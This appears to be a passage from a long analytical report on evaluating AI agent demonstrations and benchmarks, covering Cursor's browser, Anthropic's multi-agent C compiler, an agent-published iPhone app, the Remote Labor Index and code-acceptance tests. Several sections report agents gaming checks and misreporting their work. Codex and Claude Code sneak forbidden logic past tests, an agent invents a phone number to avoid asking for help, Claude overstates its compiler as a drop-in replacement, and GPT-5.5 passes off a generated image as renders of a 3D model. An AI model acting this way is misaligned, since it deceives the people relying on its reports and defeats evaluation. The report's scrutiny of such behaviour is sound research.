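People steered the wider project, though. Lin had started it in November as a personal experiment, and Cursor revised the instructions as the project went on. Early instructions to implement web standards led agents to pursue obscure features in depth. The agents also neglected speed until people added explicit requirements and time limits. A later run took over a badly broken version of the code and restructured it, so new instructions could redirect work that agents had already done. Agents had copies of the official web standards, and reference images to compare their pages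 with.

Most of this is normal preparation, and none of it contradicts Lin's account of a single run. But "no human help" could be true only of the week-long run, not of the browser as a whole. Lin was more careful in February, when he wrote that the system made "the vast majority" of the commits and that its output was "almost entirely runnable" without human intervention.

Cursor could settle much of the remaining doubt by publishing its logs from the main run and the repair, which would show where people had stepped in. Lin wrote that his team had logged every agent message, system action and command output with a timestamp.

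### Originality

The top commenter in the Hacker News discussion dismissed FastRender as a non-functional wrapper for Servo, an existing browser engine. People first made that claim after reading the project's list of libraries, which shows what the code can use but not how much of the work each library does. The table compares the components Truell listed with what Lin, Willison and the commenters found in the code.

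| Component | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| HTML parsing | Servo's parser, html5ever |
| CSS cascade, which decides which style rules apply | Agents' code, with Servo's libraries for reading the rules and matching them to parts of the page |
| Layout | Agents' code for the older methods, and the Taffy library for the newer flexbox and grid methods |
| Text shaping | Agents' text system, using the HarfBuzz library |
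| Painting | Agents' painting system, using the Skia graphics library |
| JavaScript virtual machine | Developed inside a copy of Lin's own JavaScript parser project, with the existing QuickJS engine also included |

The charge that the agents just wrapped an existing engine is wrong. Willison pointed out that the browser's obvious rendering mistakes are evidence against it. Taffy's developer thought the older layout methods looked like custom code, similar to Servo's but not identical, though he had not compared them closely. Even a browser engineer who, in a reply to wilsonzlin, called the code a tangle of spaghetti and its design nonsense agreed that the agents had neither just connected libraries nor copied an existing browser.

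Another commenter found passages that closely resembled Servo's code. The one quoted in the discussion is a short function that returns a setting, and many programmers would write it the same way. But Servo probably influenced the agents more broadly. According to a blogger quoted in Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), the agents' planning documents show that they used Servo and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, as guides.

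Truell's "from-scratch" claim is also wrong. He listed HTML parsing as part of the from-scratch engine, but it came from Servo. He also listed a custom JavaScript virtual machine, but its code grew out of a project Lin had already written. JavaScript did not work in the version shown to Willison because one agent had switched it off while others were still building the JavaScript engine. Lin said another agent had added QuickJS as a stopgap rather than wait for them.

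Lin proposed a looser standard, under which a browser is "from scratch" if it uses only libraries that other major browsers use. Skia and HarfBuzz would meet this standard, but Taffy and QuickJS would not, because Chrome, Firefox and Safari use neither. Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves and began removing the libraries.

He attributed the agents' use of libraries to an oversight in the instructions. Cursor had told the agents to build the browser from scratch but had not specified which libraries they could use. A later run with an explicit list of forbidden libraries corrected the problem. Anyone could see from a short file that the agents had departed from the goal, but Truell announced that they had met it.

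### Usefulness

Lin told Willison that Cursor never intended the browser to be usable or ready for the public. He wanted to study how the agents behaved, and chose a browser because it is a huge, well-specified project whose progress is easy to see. Another Cursor engineer told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". The criticism that FastRender is worse than Chrome is therefore irrelevant.

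A fairer test is whether the code would be a good basis for further work. Software Improvement Group gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. It sells the tool that produced these scores, so it has an interest in finding messy code, but the browser engineer reached a similar conclusion by reading the code.

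The firm also estimates that writing this much code would normally take about 110 person-years. That estimate is based on the total amount of code, including any the browser did not need. The firm cites a cost estimate of several million dollars at list prices, which is also rough because Cursor has not published the bill.

The experiment was more useful to Cursor as research and publicity than as a browser. When Cursor offered long-running agents to more paying customers in February, its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* presented them as the result of research that included "how Cursor built a web browser". In July, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* called the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

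### A browser from one agent and one developer

Less than two weeks after criticising FastRender, the developer embedding-shape released a rival browser made with a single agent. Like FastRender, it was written in Rust. The developer had allowed three days for the work and banned third-party Rust libraries. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* reports about 20,000 lines of code, of which 14,000 were for the engine and Linux support and 6,000 were for Windows and macOS. The browser relied on the operating system to draw images and text. The agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2, the model Cursor had credited for FastRender, so a better model doesn't explain the difference between the two projects.

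In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) tested the single-agent browser on his blog. The layout, colour gradients and subscription icon were right, but one image was missing. He had expected a browser to require a sophisticated swarm of agents and millions of lines of code. In a Hacker News exchange with Imustaskforhelp, he called the single-agent browser the more impressive result and said he was still waiting for a compelling example of what a swarm could do.

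The comparison isn't controlled. embedding-shapes is a skilled engineer who guided the agent for three days, while Cursor's agents ran for a week without guidance. FastRender also had a much larger scope, including its own JavaScript engine. Willison tested the rival on one page. The rival is therefore weak evidence of what a single agent can do without help, and it does not refute Lin's claim that a swarm can keep working for a week.

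It does undermine the idea that the pages Cursor showed required hundreds of agents. By Lin's own account, his simpler system could already produce a basic browser without JavaScript before he built the swarm, and he turned to many agents because completing a full engine with one would have been too slow. The case for the swarm therefore rests on the harder parts of a browser, and the most important of those, JavaScript, was switched off in January.

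The amount of code is not good evidence for the swarm either. In July, Lin had the old swarm and a redesigned one rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual. He graded both on tests the agents did not know about. After four hours, the new swarm had passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models used, and the old one 11% to 77%. With one combination of models, both eventually passed every test, but the old swarm needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

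## Demonstrations that record human help: a C compiler and an iPhone app, 2026

Much of the dispute over Cursor's browser was about how people had helped the agents, and Cursor had published too little to settle it. In early 2026 other researchers released ambitious agent projects and described the human help more fully. These projects include a C compiler that a team of agents wrote at Anthropic, an iPhone app that an agent published for a group of outside researchers, and an attempt to train a neural network to work as a computer.

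### A C compiler from sixteen agents

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he used 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the programming language C. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000 in model fees. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, including the "torture tests" of GCC, a standard free C compiler. He reported that it could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It also compiled several widely used databases and the game Doom.

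The set-up was simpler than Cursor's. Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed-off working environment, with no internet access. Whenever a session ended, a new one started. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file that the others could see, rather than getting work from a planner.

Carlini wrote that most of his own effort went into the tests, the feedback and the rest of the agents' environment:

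- He found good test suites and wrote scripts to check whether real software packages compiled.
- He watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added an automatic check to stop such changes.
- He cut the test output to a few lines and added an option to run a 1% or 10% sample, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running tests.
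- He gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, writing documentation or criticising the design.

Carlini's most important contribution came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini wrote a program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down from there. This let each agent work on a different bug.

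### Whether the compiler was unassisted

Claude wrote all of *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, Anthropic's public code page for the project, except one paragraph. In that paragraph, a person explains that a human wrote test cases for Claude to pass but "never interactively pair-programmed with Claude". By this account, no human typed or corrected the compiler's code.

Carlini helped the agents during the two-week project, although the individual sessions were unassisted. When the 16 agents were stuck, he worked out why and built the kernel-testing program to get them past the problem. That program was an intervention, as any hint during a run is. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) quotes an X user who made the same objection, that an engineer had to keep redesigning tests and creating workarounds.

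Carlini disclosed the kinds of help he gave, but not a dated list of changes or the hours he spent, so readers can't tell how far the agents would have got with only the first day's tests. The $20,000 also excludes his time.

### The limits Carlini disclosed

Carlini listed the compiler's faults in the same post as its successes. On ordinary PC processors, Claude's code for one early step of starting Linux took up over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. Carlini called this cheating. The agents had also begun an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but both were still buggy, and he used GCC's versions to make the demonstration video. Programs built with Claude's compiler ran less efficiently than those built with GCC with all its optimisations switched off, and some projects did not compile at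 all. He tried hard to remove several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

He wrote that the compiler was not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one, but on Anthropic's code page, Claude wrote that it "works as a drop-in GCC replacement". A human-written paragraph near the top of that page warns that the documentation may be false and adds, "I do not recommend you use this code!" Cognition's marketing text had overstated what Devin did, whereas here an agent wrote the overstatement and Anthropic published it under a warning.

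### What users found

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler failed to compile an example from the project's own instructions: "Hello world", the one-line program most people write first when learning a language. According to *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu, 2026), the example failed on fresh installations of Fedora and Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux, because the compiler did not search the right folders for two standard files. The user's report drew over 200 comments.

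This failure is compatible with the 99% pass rate. Thousands of test programs can check thoroughly how a compiler handles C, but if they all run on similarly prepared machines, they check only one arrangement of files. The agents' containers presumably had the two files where the compiler looked for them. A user whose computer was arranged differently hit the fault on the first command. Another person got the example to work on a website for trying out compilers, which also suggests that the result depended on the machine.

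harshanu's attempt to build Linux conflicts more directly with Carlini's account. The compiler handled all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of the kernel without an error, which harshanu found impressive. Joining the results into one program then produced about 40,784 errors, which harshanu traced to faulty entries in the compiler's output. Carlini did not specify his configuration, and he had said that Claude would keep changing the code in the days after the release, so the two may not have tested quite the same thing. His claim may well be true of his own set-up, but this user could not reproduce it.

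harshanu also compiled SQLite, a small database program. It gave correct answers and passed five crash tests, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC took two hours and six minutes. That 737-fold slowdown is a little misleading. One of the 42 operations accounted for about 98% of the time, and the other 41 together were roughly ten times slower than with GCC.

harshanu explained the slow operation as a small delay repeated about a billion times. GCC's version finished it in 0.047 seconds, however, which is far too fast for a billion steps. The two versions probably searched the data in different ways, so the likelier cause is a hidden fault in the compiled program that left the answers intact. A test that checks only answers would miss it.

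In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who had built a major C compiler himself, reviewed the code. He called it a real milestone and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Several design choices seemed to him to serve the tests instead of the general problem, and he doubted that the compiler would work well far beyond its test suite. Carlini had called the work a "clean-room implementation" because the agents were offline, but Lattner thought Claude had in effect translated large parts of two well-known compiler projects, GCC and LLVM, from its training data. He did not object to learning from earlier compilers, but he found nothing new in this one.

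### What the 99% measures

The 99% is the share of tests that one finished compiler passed after agents had spent two weeks working towards those tests. Nobody has measured the success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a team of agents produces a working compiler.

Carlini had set the same task for every model in the Claude 4 series. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but failed on large real projects. Keeping the task fixed rules out one kind of cherry-picking, which is trying many projects and publishing only the best. However, he did not state how many attempts Opus 4.6 had made.

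Kapoor and colleagues blame the polarised reaction on unclear aims. The compiler was impressive compared with what agents could do before, but poor compared with a product that people rely on. They think both Carlini and Cursor should have said which comparison they meant. This criticism is slightly harsh on Carlini, who wrote that he wanted to test what models "can just barely achieve", though he put this far down a long post that opened with the kernel.

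### An iPhone app with five interventions

Kapoor and colleagues ran their own experiment, the first in a project called CRUX, whose members come from universities, government, civil society and industry. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the publishing process, which includes certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple's staff. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an off-the-shelf scaffold, with its own Mac environment and accounts.

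The team spent about eight hours and $50 preparing. It also held two dry runs, stopping each before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and fixed the bugs the runs exposed. Such preparation makes success more likely, so the main run shows what the agent could do after some tuning. Unlike most companies, the team disclosed the number of rehearsals.

In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had decided. Partway through, without a prompt, the agent found a way of checking that cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

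The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store page included a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers approved the app without raising any objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

The team had defined success as publication, and by that standard the agent succeeded. It had needed help from people five times.

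### Which interventions count against the agent

Kapoor and colleagues blame the agent for only one of the five. It could not find login details the team had given it earlier and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing those details, and the agent then found a stored access key that let it resume checking on the review. The team attributes the other four to Apple's rules or faulty infrastructure.

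The right number depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Human input | Number | Counts if the question is what the model can do | Counts if the question is what an OpenClaw user gets | Counts if the question is whether the run was unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in and approving security prompts that Apple closes to software | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Approving the app's release, as Apple requires | 1 | No | No | Yes |
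| Restarting OpenClaw after a crash | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Helping with the lost login details | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Apple's requirements are the easy cases. A human assistant would also have needed the account holder's approval, and no improvement in the agent would change that.

The crash is a harder case, and Kapoor and colleagues describe their decision on it as a judgement call. OpenClaw is the scaffold, so it is part of the agent. Someone who left the agent running over a holiday would come back to find it stopped, whichever part was to blame. Excusing the crash makes sense only if the aim is to learn about the model. Even then, a reader could argue for excusing the lost login details too, because Kapoor and colleagues describe them as a memory-management problem and a scaffold provides much of an agent's memory.

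A low number of interventions can also hide bad behaviour. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction when it should have asked the team. The team found this in the logs only later. Asking would have raised the number of interventions to six, so the agent looked better by this measure because it made up the number.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their instructions may have led the agent to invent the false number. They had told it that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. They say they did this because models increasingly recognise tests anyway, and because they wanted to make clear which requests were acceptable. Their summary reports that the agent made two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. This is more informative than the number of interventions alone.

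### Training a computer, with and without guidance

Counting the times a human helped also fails when one piece of help matters far more than another. *Can You Train a Computer?*, posted by Dimitris Papailiopoulos under the name dimitrisp in March 2026, describes a clear case. He wanted a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to act as a tiny computer that reads a program and the contents of memory, carries out one instruction, and repeats. The programs used a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. Papailiopoulos's group had already built such a network by setting its internal numbers, or weights, by hand. One of his students had spent a couple of weeks trying to train one from examples and failed.

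He gave the same prompt to two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents could train the network or set its weights by hand, but they could not write the instruction's logic into the surrounding program. The result had to be at least 99% accurate on every group of tests.

Kapoor and colleagues, including Papailiopoulos, report that both agents failed and cheated when working alone, and that Claude Code succeeded with guidance. According to Papailiopoulos, both agents first tried ordinary training, which did not work. Codex then added forbidden logic piece by piece, for example by fetching the right numbers from memory before the network saw them. Its version passed the tests, so an automatic grader would have recorded a success.

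Claude Code also took a shortcut, writing the arithmetic as plain code. When Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer, it said it was not. It then rebuilt the network as a real transformer with hand-set weights, and this version passed every test. The design needed four layers, compared with nine for his group's. The prompt allowed hand-set weights, so the solution was legitimate, but the network was not trained, and Claude Code built it only after Papailiopoulos questioned the first version.

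Papailiopoulos then began guiding the agents, because he wanted a trained network. He sent Codex about 26 messages, most of which urged it to try harder by using a bigger model, training for longer, or not quitting. He sent Claude Code 22 messages, and twice caught it breaking the rules and corrected it. He also suggested representing numbers as single bytes, which cut the network's vocabulary from about 65,000 symbols to 256. He called this arguably the most important reason the training worked.

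The network Claude Code trained got all of about 3,700 unseen single steps right. It also ran programs that were not in its training data, such as division and square roots, with over 99.5% accuracy. Codex never reached the 99% target and kept some of its forbidden logic.

Codex received more human messages, but Claude Code received much more substantial help, because one message to it contained a research idea. Papailiopoulos warned that the two agents could not be compared fairly. Codex was also working with numbers up to about 8 million, while Claude Code's went no higher than 127, and he suspected that Codex would have succeeded with the same guidance. He credited Claude Code with all of the engineering and himself with some of the important ideas.

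### The case for best-case demonstrations

People helped in all three projects, none of which yields a success rate. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless argue for running more such trials alongside benchmarks.

Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. An agent may also fail a task it could have done because a website blocked it or its budget was too small. A trial that costs $1,000 or $20,000 avoids some of these problems but is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. To find the limit of what an agent can do, they recommend running a few trials with generous resources and letting people remove obstacles unrelated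 to the skill being tested.

They use the iPhone app to show how a best-case result can give early warning. The team told Apple about it four weeks before publishing, because the same method could flood the App Store with junk. A spammer would pay for the set-up once and then about $25 per submission. The warning would hold even for a quite unreliable agent, because if only one attempt in ten succeeded, each published app would still cost only about $250 in fees, not counting the wait for approval.

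Kapoor and colleagues concede that such a result is weak evidence about a typical attempt. For the CRUX app, one success in one full attempt gives a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 100% for the success rate. They recommend also reporting a success rate for a given budget, or pass@k for a large k, where that is affordable. They add that a handful of runs is too few to rank one agent above another, and that usually only the experimenters have checked the findings.

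Best-case trials are also a weak basis for forecasts, because a single trial does not show when a capability will become routine or whether the human's part will be the last that agents take over. In both the compiler project and Papailiopoulos's experiment, a person supplied the idea that got the agents past their worst obstacle.

The CRUX team later tested whether agents could manage that part alone, and reported that they failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both papers the agents produced.

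Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, as the team acknowledges in its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents probably didn't fail for lack of resources, because both stopped with hours left and less than half of their budget for model fees spent. They had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day.

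## Success rates measured by outsiders across many agents

A few expensive trials can show the limit of what agents can do. Measuring how often they succeed requires many tasks, chosen without regard to which ones a particular agent does well, and judges who don't work for the agent's developer. Several groups have run such tests since 2025, and success rates range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the agent, the tasks and the judge.

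### The Remote Labor Index

Cognition claimed in 2024 that Devin could earn money on Upwork. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a much broader test of whether agents can do freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects in 23 fields, most of them bought from experienced Upwork freelancers.

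Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. One project was a set of five short animations of a pair of earbuds, another was furniture layouts and bathroom designs for a flat, and a third was a browser game in which falling objects merge. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200. The agent receives the brief and the files, is told not to ask questions, and must deliver finished work without human help.

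Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's work has small flaws, they allow the agent similar ones. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is called the "automation rate". Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports 40 judges in total.

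The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. The worst of the six agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on two, so only a few successes determined the ranking at launch. Manus also succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Its six were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%.

Many failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had several of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

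### How far to trust the judges

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show that they agreed more often than chance. When nearly every deliverable fails, judges will nearly always agree, even if they have different opinions about which few succeed. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The real judges probably each passed somewhat more than 2.5%, since a success needed a majority. That would make chance agreement lower, so they may well have done better than chance.

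The team's audits are better evidence. The team rechecked every deliverable that the judges had passed, so the results can include few false successes. Two of the researchers also checked 50 random projects for wrongful failures and found none. But 50 is a small sample, and the team calculated that the rate of wrongful failures could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the success rate of Manus, the best agent. Manus's true success rate could therefore have been around 8%, although nothing in the audit suggests that it was.

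Either way, the rate was low, and far below what an audience might have expected from agents that companies were already selling as workers.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best rate rose quickly in 2026. In July, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported new results for three models, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

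The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports a success rate of 15.8%, consistent with 38 successes in 240 projects. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the same figure without confidence intervals, though these are easy to add.

| Agent | Scaffold | Successes implied by the rate | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
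| Manus | Its own | 6 | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Improved in-house scaffold | 9 | 3.8% | 2% to 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.2% | 2% to 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI with a critic | 15 | 6.3% | 4% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with a critic | 20 | 8.3% | 5% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with a critic | 38 | 15.8% | 12% to 21% |

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best agents available in December 2026 would probably do better than 15.8%.

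The scaffolds improved along with the models, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise each explains. At launch, agents in Scale's computer-use scaffold had one hour per project by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34. By July, an agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and, for some tasks, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this review especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own output.

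Brand and Burnham (2026), in the outside review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the first round probably understated what the models could do, because few of the necessary programs were preinstalled and the models had only an hour for projects that take a person days. But they also learned that the testers had extended the time limit and added software before testing Opus 4.5, whose success rate was still only about 4%.

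Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 allow the cleanest comparison because they ran in the same scaffold. Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often. It also had a larger budget, $150 per project against $50 for Opus 4.8, but it costs more to run, and the testers set both limits so that most projects would finish within them. Most of the gain is therefore probably due to the model.

The $150 budget for each project is three-quarters of the $200 median price. If every project used the full amount, each success would cost about $950 in model fees, while the professionals charged $633 on average. The real cost is lower because many projects finish under the limit, but a client would also have to find the one good deliverable in six.

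### What the index leaves out

The index draws on the marketplace in Cognition's video but does not rerun Devin's task. Most of the projects are in video, design, audio, architecture and 3D modelling. Its 23 fields include web development and games but not machine learning, where the road-damage job would belong. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming and desktop and mobile apps, largely because judges could not easily inspect the results in a web browser. Coding agents may therefore do much better on software jobs than the index suggests.

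Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing, because agents could already do many of those projects and the results would not have been informative. That is sensible for tracking progress, but it makes the success rate lower than it would be on a random sample of freelance jobs. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, which favours the agents. Working out what the client wanted was the part of the Upwork job that went wrong in Devin's video.

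Brand and Burnham collected figures in February 2026 that show how much the success rate a company can truthfully advertise depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.2 matched or beat a professional in 71% of tasks on GDPval, a test of mostly research and writing tasks that OpenAI, the model's developer, designed and ran. The same model's best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. In both tests, people compared the model's work with a professional's.

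The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as the time a professional needed for a project went up. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that people do more quickly, such as transcribing music.

Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful in practice as they improve on such tests, but they point out that the tasks are self-contained, unlike real jobs. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has tried agents on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could "not yet" automate its work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested in a later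 round, including two of the strongest public ones, met Epoch's standard for an employee. That standard is high, and an agent could miss it and still be very useful.

### Upwork's study of agents with expert feedback

Upwork published its own study in November 2025, using more than 300 of its clients' jobs. It announced that feedback from human experts raised agents' completion rates by "up to 70%". That figure is a relative increase over the same agent working alone, not a completion rate or a gain of 70 percentage points. In engineering and architecture, for example, GPT-5 completed 30% of jobs alone and 50% with feedback, a gain of 20 percentage points, or two thirds of the starting rate.

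The lower number is the unassisted rate, and it is still far above the 1.7% that GPT-5 scored on the Remote Labor Index. The two results don't conflict, because Upwork deliberately picked simple, well-defined jobs priced under $500. Upwork earns its money from people who hire freelancers, so it benefits from a finding that agents need human experts. The finding is still plausible, given how much one suggestion helped in some of the projects from early 2026. A company that advertised the 50% without mentioning the experts would be hiding the fact that some of the jobs needed their help.

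### Web agents on an easy test and a harder one

Web agents, which click through websites for a user, allow a more direct comparison between developers' figures and an outside test. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, an older set of tasks on 15 websites. OpenAI reported 87% for its agent Operator, and the start-up Browser Use reported 89% for its own agent.

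In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue and colleagues tested agents on 300 new tasks across 136 live websites and had people judge the results. Operator succeeded on 61% of the tasks and Browser Use on 30%, although the two products had previously looked equally good.

WebVoyager was easy partly because many of its tasks involved looking up information that a search engine could find. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that ran a Google search and opened one of the results, and it solved 51% of the tasks. An agent could therefore score well without being able to fill in a form or navigate an unfamiliar site. The automated judgments of whether an agent had succeeded were also unreliable and often differed from people's.

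The developers could have counted every attempt, without cherry-picking, and still reported a rate that gave customers little idea of how the agents would perform on other websites. Web agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so 61% and 30% are historical figures, but the same doubt would apply to a new agent that scored 90% on an easy test.

Automated judges have not stopped being a problem. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human judges' 3.3%. On newer models, it was far too generous:

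| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's deliverables was supposed to include a 3D model of a bathroom and pictures made from that model. The 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which today's agents still do poorly. The automated judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress. But a company that relied on it would have reported two to three times the success rate that human clients would see, even without cherry-picking any runs. Cognition also used an AI evaluator for Devin's 74.2% figure in 2024.

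### Whether agents succeed again

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy. Yao and colleagues had already seen a gap between the two in 2024. In their simulated shop, GPT-4o handled about 61% of customers' requests on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on every one of eight attempts.

Recent agents can do much better on tasks that suit them. Ruby on Rails (2026), an open-source web-development project, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on a set of 21 tasks, which works out at three runs per task, and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. These numbers are enough to estimate pass^3, the chance of three successes out of three:

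1. Fable 5.1 failed five runs in total.
2. It never solved one of the tasks, which accounts for three of those failures.
3. The other two failures fell either on one task or on two different ones.
4. It therefore solved 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks every time, giving a pass^3 of 86% or 90%.

Fable 5.1's single-run success rate was 92%, and requiring three successes in a row lowered it only slightly. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^3 would have been 0.92³, or about 78%. Most of the failures came from one task that Fable 5.1 could not do at all, and a customer can learn to avoid such a task more easily than random failures.

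OpenAI has started to publish this kind of figure too. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of questions on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports. Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, designed the test, but the result comes from OpenAI. Astra's success rate on a single attempt must be at least 62.5% and is unlikely to be much above 91%, the rate if all the questions were equally hard. A launch announcement would once have led with the single-attempt rate, but the five-attempt rate is more useful to an analyst who wants to stop checking every answer.

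### Code that maintainers would accept

Tests can also be too lenient about what counts as a success. An agent solves a SWE-bench task if its code passes the project's tests, but the people who maintain a project may reject code that works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which agents with high scores on such tests often wrote code that maintainers would not accept.

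METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review agents' solutions. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Because maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, METR also had them review human-written solutions that the projects had merged. They accepted only about two thirds of these, and the estimate of one half already accounts for that. By this standard, an agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks would produce acceptable code on about 30%.

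The other half may still have been useful. The agents had one attempt and could not revise their work after review, as human programmers routinely do. They also dated from 2024 and 2025. But the result is hard to reconcile with the high merge rates of Devin's pull requests, unless users give Devin easier work or review it less closely than METR's reviewers did. A large share of Devin's merged pull requests have no review on record, which suggests that less careful review is part of the explanation.

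Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. More than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Code scores nothing unless it meets all the criteria called "blockers". Other criteria, such as style and readability, can then add to its score. Ordinary tests check most of what the code does, and a language model grades its quality.

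The blockers can be strict. In one task, an agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same message, but the maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The objection is reasonable, but FrontierCode gives the solution zero for a problem that a reviewer could have fixed with one comment.

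Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. Devin failed a SWE-bench task in 2024 because of a similar oversight.

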